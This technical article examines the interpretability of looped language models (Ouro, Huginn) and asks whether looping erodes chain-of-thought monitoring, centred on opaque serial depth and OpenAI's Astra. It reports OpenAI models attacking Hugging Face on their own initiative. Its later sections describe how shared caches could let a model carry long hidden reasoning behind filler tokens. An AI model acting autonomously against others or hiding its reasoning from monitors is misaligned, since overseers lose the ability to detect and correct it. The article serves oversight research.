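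Massoli and colleagues fitted a tuned lens at each loop to read facts from the model's state. When the loss covered only the last of eight loops, facts became readable gradually. The readings reached 95% of their final value after about 3.9 loops when the model had to memorise facts about 20,000 people, and after about 6.7 loops with 100,000 people. Because the lens was fitted at each loop, the delay wasn't just a mismatch with the output layer.

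When the loss covered every loop, nearly all the readable information was available after the first loop in all eight configurations. Both kinds of model ended with almost the same amount of readable information. The models trained with this loss also had a separate normalisation for each loop's reading, so supervision may not be the only cause of the early readability. Still, recalling these facts evidently doesn't require readability to rise slowly, and training can remove the slow rise.

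Looped models may also be easier to read than ordinary ones even when they are trained only on their last output. In the looped models trained this way, the readings reached half their final value 23–65% of the way through the layers, compared with 81–88% in ordinary models of the same width and unrolled depth.

We can read a model's prediction after a loop and still know little about how the model reached it. When Ouro was given a prompt about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, its top-ranked token was already "Paris" after one loop. The model could have identified France and then recalled its capital, or used the strong association between the tower and the city.

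For most tokens, the answer read at the end of each loop doesn't change. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in the Ouro and Parcae families and the retrofitted OLMo, the top-ranked token after the first loop was already the final one for 76–89% of generated tokens, compared with only 33% in Huginn. In the models other than Huginn, 73–88% of the later change in probabilities came after the top-ranked token had stopped changing. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, find that part of the change in Huginn and Ouro-1.4B raises or lowers all the candidates' scores together, without changing their order.

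### Edits that Ouro undoes

The Jacobian lens can read states inside a loop, where Ouro's output layer alone is of little use. The lens multiplies a state by the matrix $J$ before applying the output layer. When Ouro was given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens produced words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. The prompt never mentions Italy, so "Italy" was an intermediate idea rather than a word copied from it.

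The same matrix gives a direction for editing. If $u$ is the output layer's vector for a token, the token's direction in the earlier state is

$$d = \frac{J^{\top}u}{\lVert J^{\top}u\rVert}, \qquad h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

The second formula removes the state's component along the token's direction. For example, if $h$ is $(3,4)$ and $d$ is $(1,0)$, the result is $(0,4)$. An experimenter can also swap one concept for another by moving the state's component from the first concept's direction to the second's.

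Wang and Reid used such swaps on questions that require an intermediate concept, such as a country. They counted how often Ouro-2.6B's answer changed to the one the new concept implied.

| Loops edited | All questions | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 of 192 (38%) | 33 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| 2 only | 40 of 192 (21%) | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
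| 4 only | 48 of 192 (25%) | 30 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

The remaining 48 questions were about numbers, and no edit changed their answers. Editing only loop 3 worked in 29% of all cases. When Wang and Reid edited the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, its answer changed in 42% of cases.

The rankings at the end of each loop show why a single edit often failed. When an edit in loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached seventh place by the end of that loop, but the later loops rebuilt the original answer. By the end of loop 4, the original was back in first place and the new answer had dropped to 44th. When an edit in loop 4 failed, the original answer was already in first place, and the new one typically got no higher than eleventh.

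Wang and Reid conclude that an edit must continue through all of Ouro's remaining loops. That holds for months and animals, but for countries, editing loop 2 alone worked almost as well as editing all three. The directions for different countries were less alike than those for different months, so a country may be easier to replace cleanly.

Ouro recovered even more clearly when Wang and Reid deleted a concept. Removing one direction in loop 2 left all 42 originally correct answers intact, while removing it in loops 2, 3 and 4 left 30. Ouro receives its input only once, so the later loops must have rebuilt the concept from other information in the state. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions at each point in loop 2, only six answers stayed correct, compared with 37 when they removed ten random directions from every loop they edited. The later loops can restore a small deletion but not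 a large one, so an experimenter who removed a single direction would have wrongly concluded that loop 2 didn't matter.

### Huginn's two-loop reach

In Huginn, a concept stays readable once it appears. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first from the second or third loop and remained readable through all 16. But each lens used to read the state worked only in the one or two loops before the state it was built to predict, so Wang and Reid needed several lenses to follow the word.

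Edits also had little effect on the answer unless they were made in the last stretch of loops. Swapping concepts in that stretch changed 25 of 192 answers, exactly as many as swapping them in the last three stretches together. Swapping them only in the second-to-last stretch changed five. Deleting a concept in the last stretch left 17 of 28 correct answers unchanged, while deleting one in the stretch before left all 28 unchanged. The swaps had a low success rate partly because Huginn answered only 44% of the original questions correctly.

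Huginn seems to recompute the concept from the injected input in every loop, which would explain both why the concept lasts and why the edits are short-lived. When Wang and Reid cut off the input from the eighth loop, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about chance. Cutting off the input may also disrupt the block because it never happens in training, so replacing the input is a fairer test. When they injected the encoding of a slightly different prompt partway through, in one case as late as the twelfth loop, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials.

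Huginn receives a fresh copy of the original question in every loop, which works against an ordinary edit to the state. Changing the injected input is a more effective way to change what Huginn processes.

### Words the model had not thought of

Wang and Reid also tested whether a model could report a concept they had put into its state. In one test, they waited until the model had computed a concept and was about to name it, then swapped it for another. Huginn ranked the new concept among its five most likely words in 98% of cases (124 of 126), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen3.6-27B.

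In the other test, they added a concept unrelated to anything the model was computing and asked the model what it was thinking of. Huginn never ranked any of 97 such concepts among its top 100 words, however strongly they were added. Qwen3.6-27B failed in the same way, but Ouro ranked the added concept first in 31% of cases. At the greatest strength, "lightning" rose from 7,524th to eighth in Ouro, but only from 15,969th to 3,151st in Huginn.

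The model needs little insight into its own state to achieve the 98% result, because it was already preparing to name a concept and the edit replaced that concept close to the output. The second test requires more insight, because the model has to turn an unexpected signal into a word.

Wang and Reid connect Ouro's success with deep supervision, since Ouro was the only one of the three models trained to produce an output after every loop. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to confirm it. Huginn also restores its original input at every loop, which could weaken an added concept, and Qwen3.6-27B differs from both in size and training data.

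### False readings

Some of the clearest-looking patterns in these experiments were artifacts of the lenses. Wang and Reid first built a lens for Ouro that predicted only the model's final state. It produced mostly punctuation for the first three loops, which could have been mistaken for evidence that those loops did nothing. Lenses built for the end of each loop produced "Italy" from the second loop onwards.

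A similar problem affected Huginn. With four lenses spread over 16 loops, the number of readable concepts seemed to grow steadily with depth because later states happened to be closer to the states their lenses predicted. After Wang and Reid added a lens for every remaining loop, the count was roughly level through the middle of the model.

The Jacobian lens also can't distinguish missing information from information the model is storing for later, because it measures how a state influences later predictions. When Ouro had to remember a list of words, one method of reading the state found 2.4 of them and another found 4.9, but neither number measures the model's memory.

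### Present, readable and used

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a value from a model's state. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can succeed on a value the model didn't compute and fail on one it did, even though researchers often use probe results as evidence of whether the model computed a value.

The first experiment used a digit that Ouro-1.4B only had to copy from the question. At the last token of the prompt, a standard probe recovered the digit 15–23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shalev Merin then made ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the average of their states from each one to remove what they had in common. A probe trained on the differences recovered the digit 92–97% of the time. The standard probe had usually missed a digit that was present in the state, which is another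 reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Lu and colleagues' failure to find intermediate results.

The second probe could also recover the colour mentioned in an irrelevant sentence. Traces of the whole prompt seem to reach the last token, so a probe that appears to find a computed sum may instead be combining traces of the original numbers. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites earlier evidence that probes can recover information that a model holds but never needs for its task.

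Shalev Merin next gave Ouro-1.4B word problems with the answer $a+b-c$ and looked for $a+b$, which the model never writes. Just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer, its state contained a signal that followed the sum in addition problems and the difference in subtraction problems. The signal made up less than 1% of the variation that remained after removing copies of the inputs and the answer. It might not be an intermediate result, because a model that had already found the answer could produce it by adding $c$ back. Editing the signal changed the written digit in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random edit, so its role remains unresolved.

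An ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, provided a clearer example of a value that was readable but unused. Shalev Merin asked it for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. Replacing the country in the state at the city's token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of cases. A simple readout identified the country 92–100% of the time at the last token of the prompt, but replacing it there did not change the answer.

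### Following a chain of facts

Massoli and colleagues provide the best evidence that a looped model uses intermediate results that researchers can read. They studied small models that others had trained on chains of stored facts. Each question gives a starting entity and a series of relations, as in "the employer of the sister of X", and the model must recall every link from its weights. Training rewarded only the final answer, yet probes detected the intermediate entities in the right order as the loops went on.

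Massoli and colleagues tested whether the model used the entities identified in its state, with ten-link questions and a model that ran six loops. At one token, they replaced the part of the state that identified the current entity with the same part from another question. They left everything else unchanged, including the remaining relations. The model then gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79–99% of cases, depending on the loop they edited.

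Two controls make this convincing. Edits at the second to fifth loops succeeded 68–82 percentage points less often when they replaced a random part of the state of the same size. When the replacement came from a question that led to the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. The later loops evidently depended on which entity the state represented and hardly at all on how the model had found it.

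One loop after an edit, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed to match the new entity, and the third had changed in 31–71% of cases. A loop therefore usually covers more than one link of the chain, even in a model whose intermediate results are easy to read.

The next loop can't always use an entity that a probe can read from the state. Massoli and colleagues mention a finding from the work on DiscoLoop, another looped model, that a probe could identify the intermediate entity, but the entity's form didn't match what the next loop needed.

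### Adapting the tools

Standard recording tools store one state per layer, so in a looped model they keep only the last loop's state and give no warning. Wang and Reid therefore counted each use of a layer separately. Huginn starts from a random state, so they had to hold that state fixed to compare two runs of the same prompt. They also had to make sure that Huginn's code tracked gradients through the loops, because otherwise every matrix in the Jacobian lens came out as zero.

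Circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour to particular components, needs a similar change. An attention head can do different things in different loops, so a circuit must specify both the head and the loop. To test what a head does in one loop, the experimenter has to edit its activity in that loop, because changing its weights would affect every loop.

Sparse autoencoders seem to be untried on looped language models. They learn a large set of directions from a model's states and describe each state as a combination of a few of them. Wang and Reid used a simpler, related method that replaces the learned directions with the Jacobian lens's direction for each token. They applied it to a riddle about Italy's currency before 2002, which Ouro correctly answered with "lira". In Ouro's states, the method picked out "Italy" more often from loop to loop and "euro" less often after the second loop.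 But even 50 directions per state accounted for only 21.5% of the variation in Ouro's states and 10.2% in Huginn's.

Learned directions might capture more of the state, since they needn't correspond to single words. Researchers would have to decide whether to train one set on all the loops or a separate set for each. A shared set would let them follow the same feature from loop to loop, but in Ouro it would also have to cover the very different states at the middle and end of a loop. Separate sets could fit each loop more closely, but researchers would then have to work out which features in one loop correspond to those in the next.

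## Do loops hide more reasoning than extra layers do?

Researchers can get at most a guess or a concept from the state after a loop. That is far less than overseers can read in a chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models now write out in full sentences before their final answer. Looping lets a model compute more before each written token, so some safety researchers worry that looped models will write down less of their reasoning.

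A looped transformer can do no more hidden computation than an ordinary transformer of the same unrolled depth. But developers may find it easier to add loops than layers, and one memory-saving method for looped models removes the limit on hidden steps.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators worked out what had happened partly by reading the models' chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, told Gizmodo that the work would have been "greatly undermined" without them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and answers.

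Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model's written reasoning offers a real opportunity for oversight, even though it need not be honest or complete. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. Pachocki and Shlegeris later disagreed about looping.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer passes its results only to later layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of computation to devise. A model with 100 layers would have to write something down after every 100 layers of computation, which gives overseers several chances to notice the plan, though they might not understand what they read.

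### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. They break a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark the points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between those points:

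$$D = \max_u \ \text{Depth}(f_u)$$

Here $u$ is an interpretable point, and $f_u$ is the function that computes it from earlier interpretable points. The depth of a function is the length of the longest chain in the shallowest circuit that computes it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of answers could replace any amount of reasoning.

Operations that can run at the same time add no depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps instead of seven, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two. Widening a layer therefore adds little depth compared with adding another layer. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 operations for the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

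Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of each token's vector, $S$ is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens, each layer contributes $48 + 13 + 17 = 78$ operations. A model that runs 64 layers once has a depth of $64 \times 78 = 4{,}992$. A model that runs 32 layers twice has a depth of $2 \times 32 \times 78$, which is also 4,992. Input injection would add only a few operations per loop.

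The loop has no advantage here, because an ordinary 64-layer stack performs exactly the same computation if each half uses the weights of the 32 looped layers. The stack can also perform many computations that the loop can't.

Two models with equal serial depth can still differ in how much multi-step work they do before writing a token, because training may make better use of the depth in one than in the other. On chains of variable assignments, for example, Saunshi and colleagues' looped model beat an ordinary one of equal unrolled depth.

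Some other designs increase depth far more than a few loops do. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, whereas looping a whole model $k$ times multiplies it by $k$. Depth has grown so slowly that Sheffield and colleagues equate even a doubling with years of ordinary scaling. Among openly released models that reason in text, they found none with a depth above 17,000.

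Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude from their measure some ways a model can become harder to oversee. They count written tokens as interpretable if the model first learned to use them by imitating human-made text or other media, even if later training makes its reasoning garbled. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before they train the model, but its written reasoning can become less informative without changing the depth.

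### The case of GPT-6 Astra

These questions became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) drew attention to the model's use of recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues objected that the article had caused undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

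Pachocki's public claim was narrower: he said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't mention loops, and Raschka notes that a model with more ordinary layers would fit this description equally well, though he thinks Astra probably does loop. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still treated the looping as a news report that OpenAI had not confirmed.

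A looped transformer still outputs a token at the end of each forward pass, and it can use those tokens to reason in text. Some of the alarm came from misunderstanding this. Kahn, for example, writes that the model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought.

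The factor of two is hard to interpret because OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. If it has 120, the guess that Astral Codex Ten uses, Astra could apply anywhere from 60 to 240. GPT-4 is also an old model, and later models may have had fewer layers. If the model just before Astra had 80, Astra could be three times as deep and still satisfy Pachocki's statement. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models.

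### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI reports in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder for overseers to monitor than earlier models' (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach a given accuracy, which leaves overseers less reasoning to read. Raschka doubts that looping is the cause. More capable models often reason more briefly because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Raschka compares Sol with its smaller sibling Luna, which uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, and doubts that anyone is seriously worried about Sol's shorter reasoning. The comparison shows that reasoning can get shorter without looping, but it doesn't rule out that looping contributed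 in Astra.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gave three reasons in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI can rely less and less on chains of thought. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which can teach them to shape what they write. They are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning. Finally, improved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

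Looping isn't on the list, and Pachocki had earlier said that the decline didn't depend on changes in architecture. He knows the model far better than his critics do, but he has an interest in defending it. His third reason is hard to separate from depth, because a deeper model might also do more without writing anything down. Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Better pretraining, more ordinary layers or more loops could each produce that ability.

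Some evidence comes from a different kind of recurrence. Raschka describes a one-billion-parameter model, the full-bandwidth transformer, in which each token's computation also receives the previous token's final hidden state. This shortened the model's written reasoning on a mathematics test without reducing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't check whether extra ordinary layers would also have shortened the reasoning.

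Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant part. To settle the question, OpenAI would need an unlooped version of Astra trained the same way, like the control models that Sukthanker and Cameron used.

### Why critics worry about later models

Shlegeris said he didn't know whether looping had made Astra much harder to monitor, but warned that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence massively and destroy the value of monitoring, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, told Tech Brew that the shift could be the worst development for AI safety so far. In a paper with Sheffield and colleagues, he makes the more measured point that a looped model can have the same depth as current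 models but could also become much deeper.

Others fear that it sets a bad example. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

The worry has a sound technical basis, because adding an ordinary layer means training new weights, whereas a developer can add a loop to a finished model by changing one number. A company under competitive pressure could add loops quickly, and outsiders might not notice.

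More loops may not make the model reason better, because the language models that researchers have tested generally stop improving near the number of loops they ran in training. Extra loops also take more computation. Astral Codex Ten points out that, on a fixed budget, a model that computes more for each token can write fewer tokens, so developers have to balance the two. They therefore have a reason to stop at a few loops, but only as long as written reasoning is the better use of the money.

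Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies regularly report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with outside verification, and suggests opaque serial depth as the measure. For secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating the depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. Pachocki's statement has nearly this form, but GPT-4's design is secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a depth from it.

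### How shared caches could remove the limit

So far, the depth of a looped model has depended on the number of loops per token, which assumes that each loop keeps its own cache of keys and values. Each loop then reads what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. Information can move to a later loop or a later token, but it can't return to an earlier loop unless the model outputs it as text.

A LessWrong forum analysis cited by Sheffield and colleagues argues that sharing caches between loops breaks this rule. Huginn can save memory by reusing a few cache slots. Suppose a model runs ten loops with five slots. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. In the next token's first loop, the model reads a result from the previous token's sixth loop. It can build on that result for five more loops and store the outcome in the slot that the following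 token's first loop will read.

Each token therefore adds about five loops to the longest hidden chain. After 100 tokens, the chain is about 500 loops long, although no token ran more than ten. The model still has to write those tokens, but they could be meaningless filler because the results travel through the cache. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth of such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Geiping and colleagues had noted that sharing makes Huginn's computation deeper than its number of loops.

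Whether a later loop can pass information to an earlier one depends on which loop's keys and values are shared. Ouro can generate text with only the keys and values from its fourth and last loop, so each new token's first loop can build on the previous token's fourth. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses keys and values from the first, so nothing from a later pass reaches an earlier one.

The argument shows that a hidden path exists, but not that any model uses it. Huginn wasn't trained with shared slots, so its training didn't teach it to carry long calculations through them. A model trained with them from the start might learn to. For Astra, the answer depends on what Pachocki meant by depth. His statement rules out such a chain if he meant the longest path through a whole response, but not if he meant the path for a single token.

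### Polishing an answer or taking new steps

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows, but a model may do much less. The measure overstates a model's hidden reasoning if later loops mostly refine an existing answer, and is more accurate if each loop carries out a step that depends on the one before.

The definition itself reflects this difference, but the published calculations can't. Take the earlier rule $x \leftarrow 0.5x + 1$. Running it 20 times takes 40 operations in a row. But the result after $n$ runs is always

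$$2 + \frac{x - 2}{2^n}$$

which takes three operations once $n$ is fixed. Since Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest possible circuit, the true depth of this loop is at most three. For a real model, finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so researchers add up the operations in the circuit they have. That gives an upper limit which counts every loop in full, including loops that hardly change the state.

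Several results suggest that looped language models use extra loops to refine an early prediction rather than to do more hidden reasoning. In most of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, the token ranked highest after the first loop was usually the final one too. Extra loops also barely improved Huginn's maths when it couldn't write out its steps, so the added depth produced very little hidden arithmetic.

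These averages are only partly reassuring, because most tokens in a text are easy to predict and overseers care most about the hard ones. If later loops change the top-ranked token at 11% of positions, they change it at 1,100 positions in a 10,000-token chain of thought. A loop could also compute information used for later tokens without changing the predicted next token, so reading that prediction wouldn't reveal it.

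Other experiments show loops taking new steps. In Massoli and colleagues' small model, which was trained only on chains of facts, later loops built on the intermediate facts that earlier loops had found. Ouro-2.6B tracked a letter through more passes than it had loops, but it needed fine-tuning and steering to do so. These experiments show that loops can carry out hidden steps, but not how often they do so when a large model works on an ordinary problem.

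A more direct test would be to train versions of one model with different numbers of loops and ask them questions that need a known number of steps, with no written reasoning. If the versions with more loops could answer questions that need more steps, their extra loops would be doing reasoning that isn't written out. Testing an ordinary model of equal unrolled depth would show whether extra layers do the same. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on Astra.
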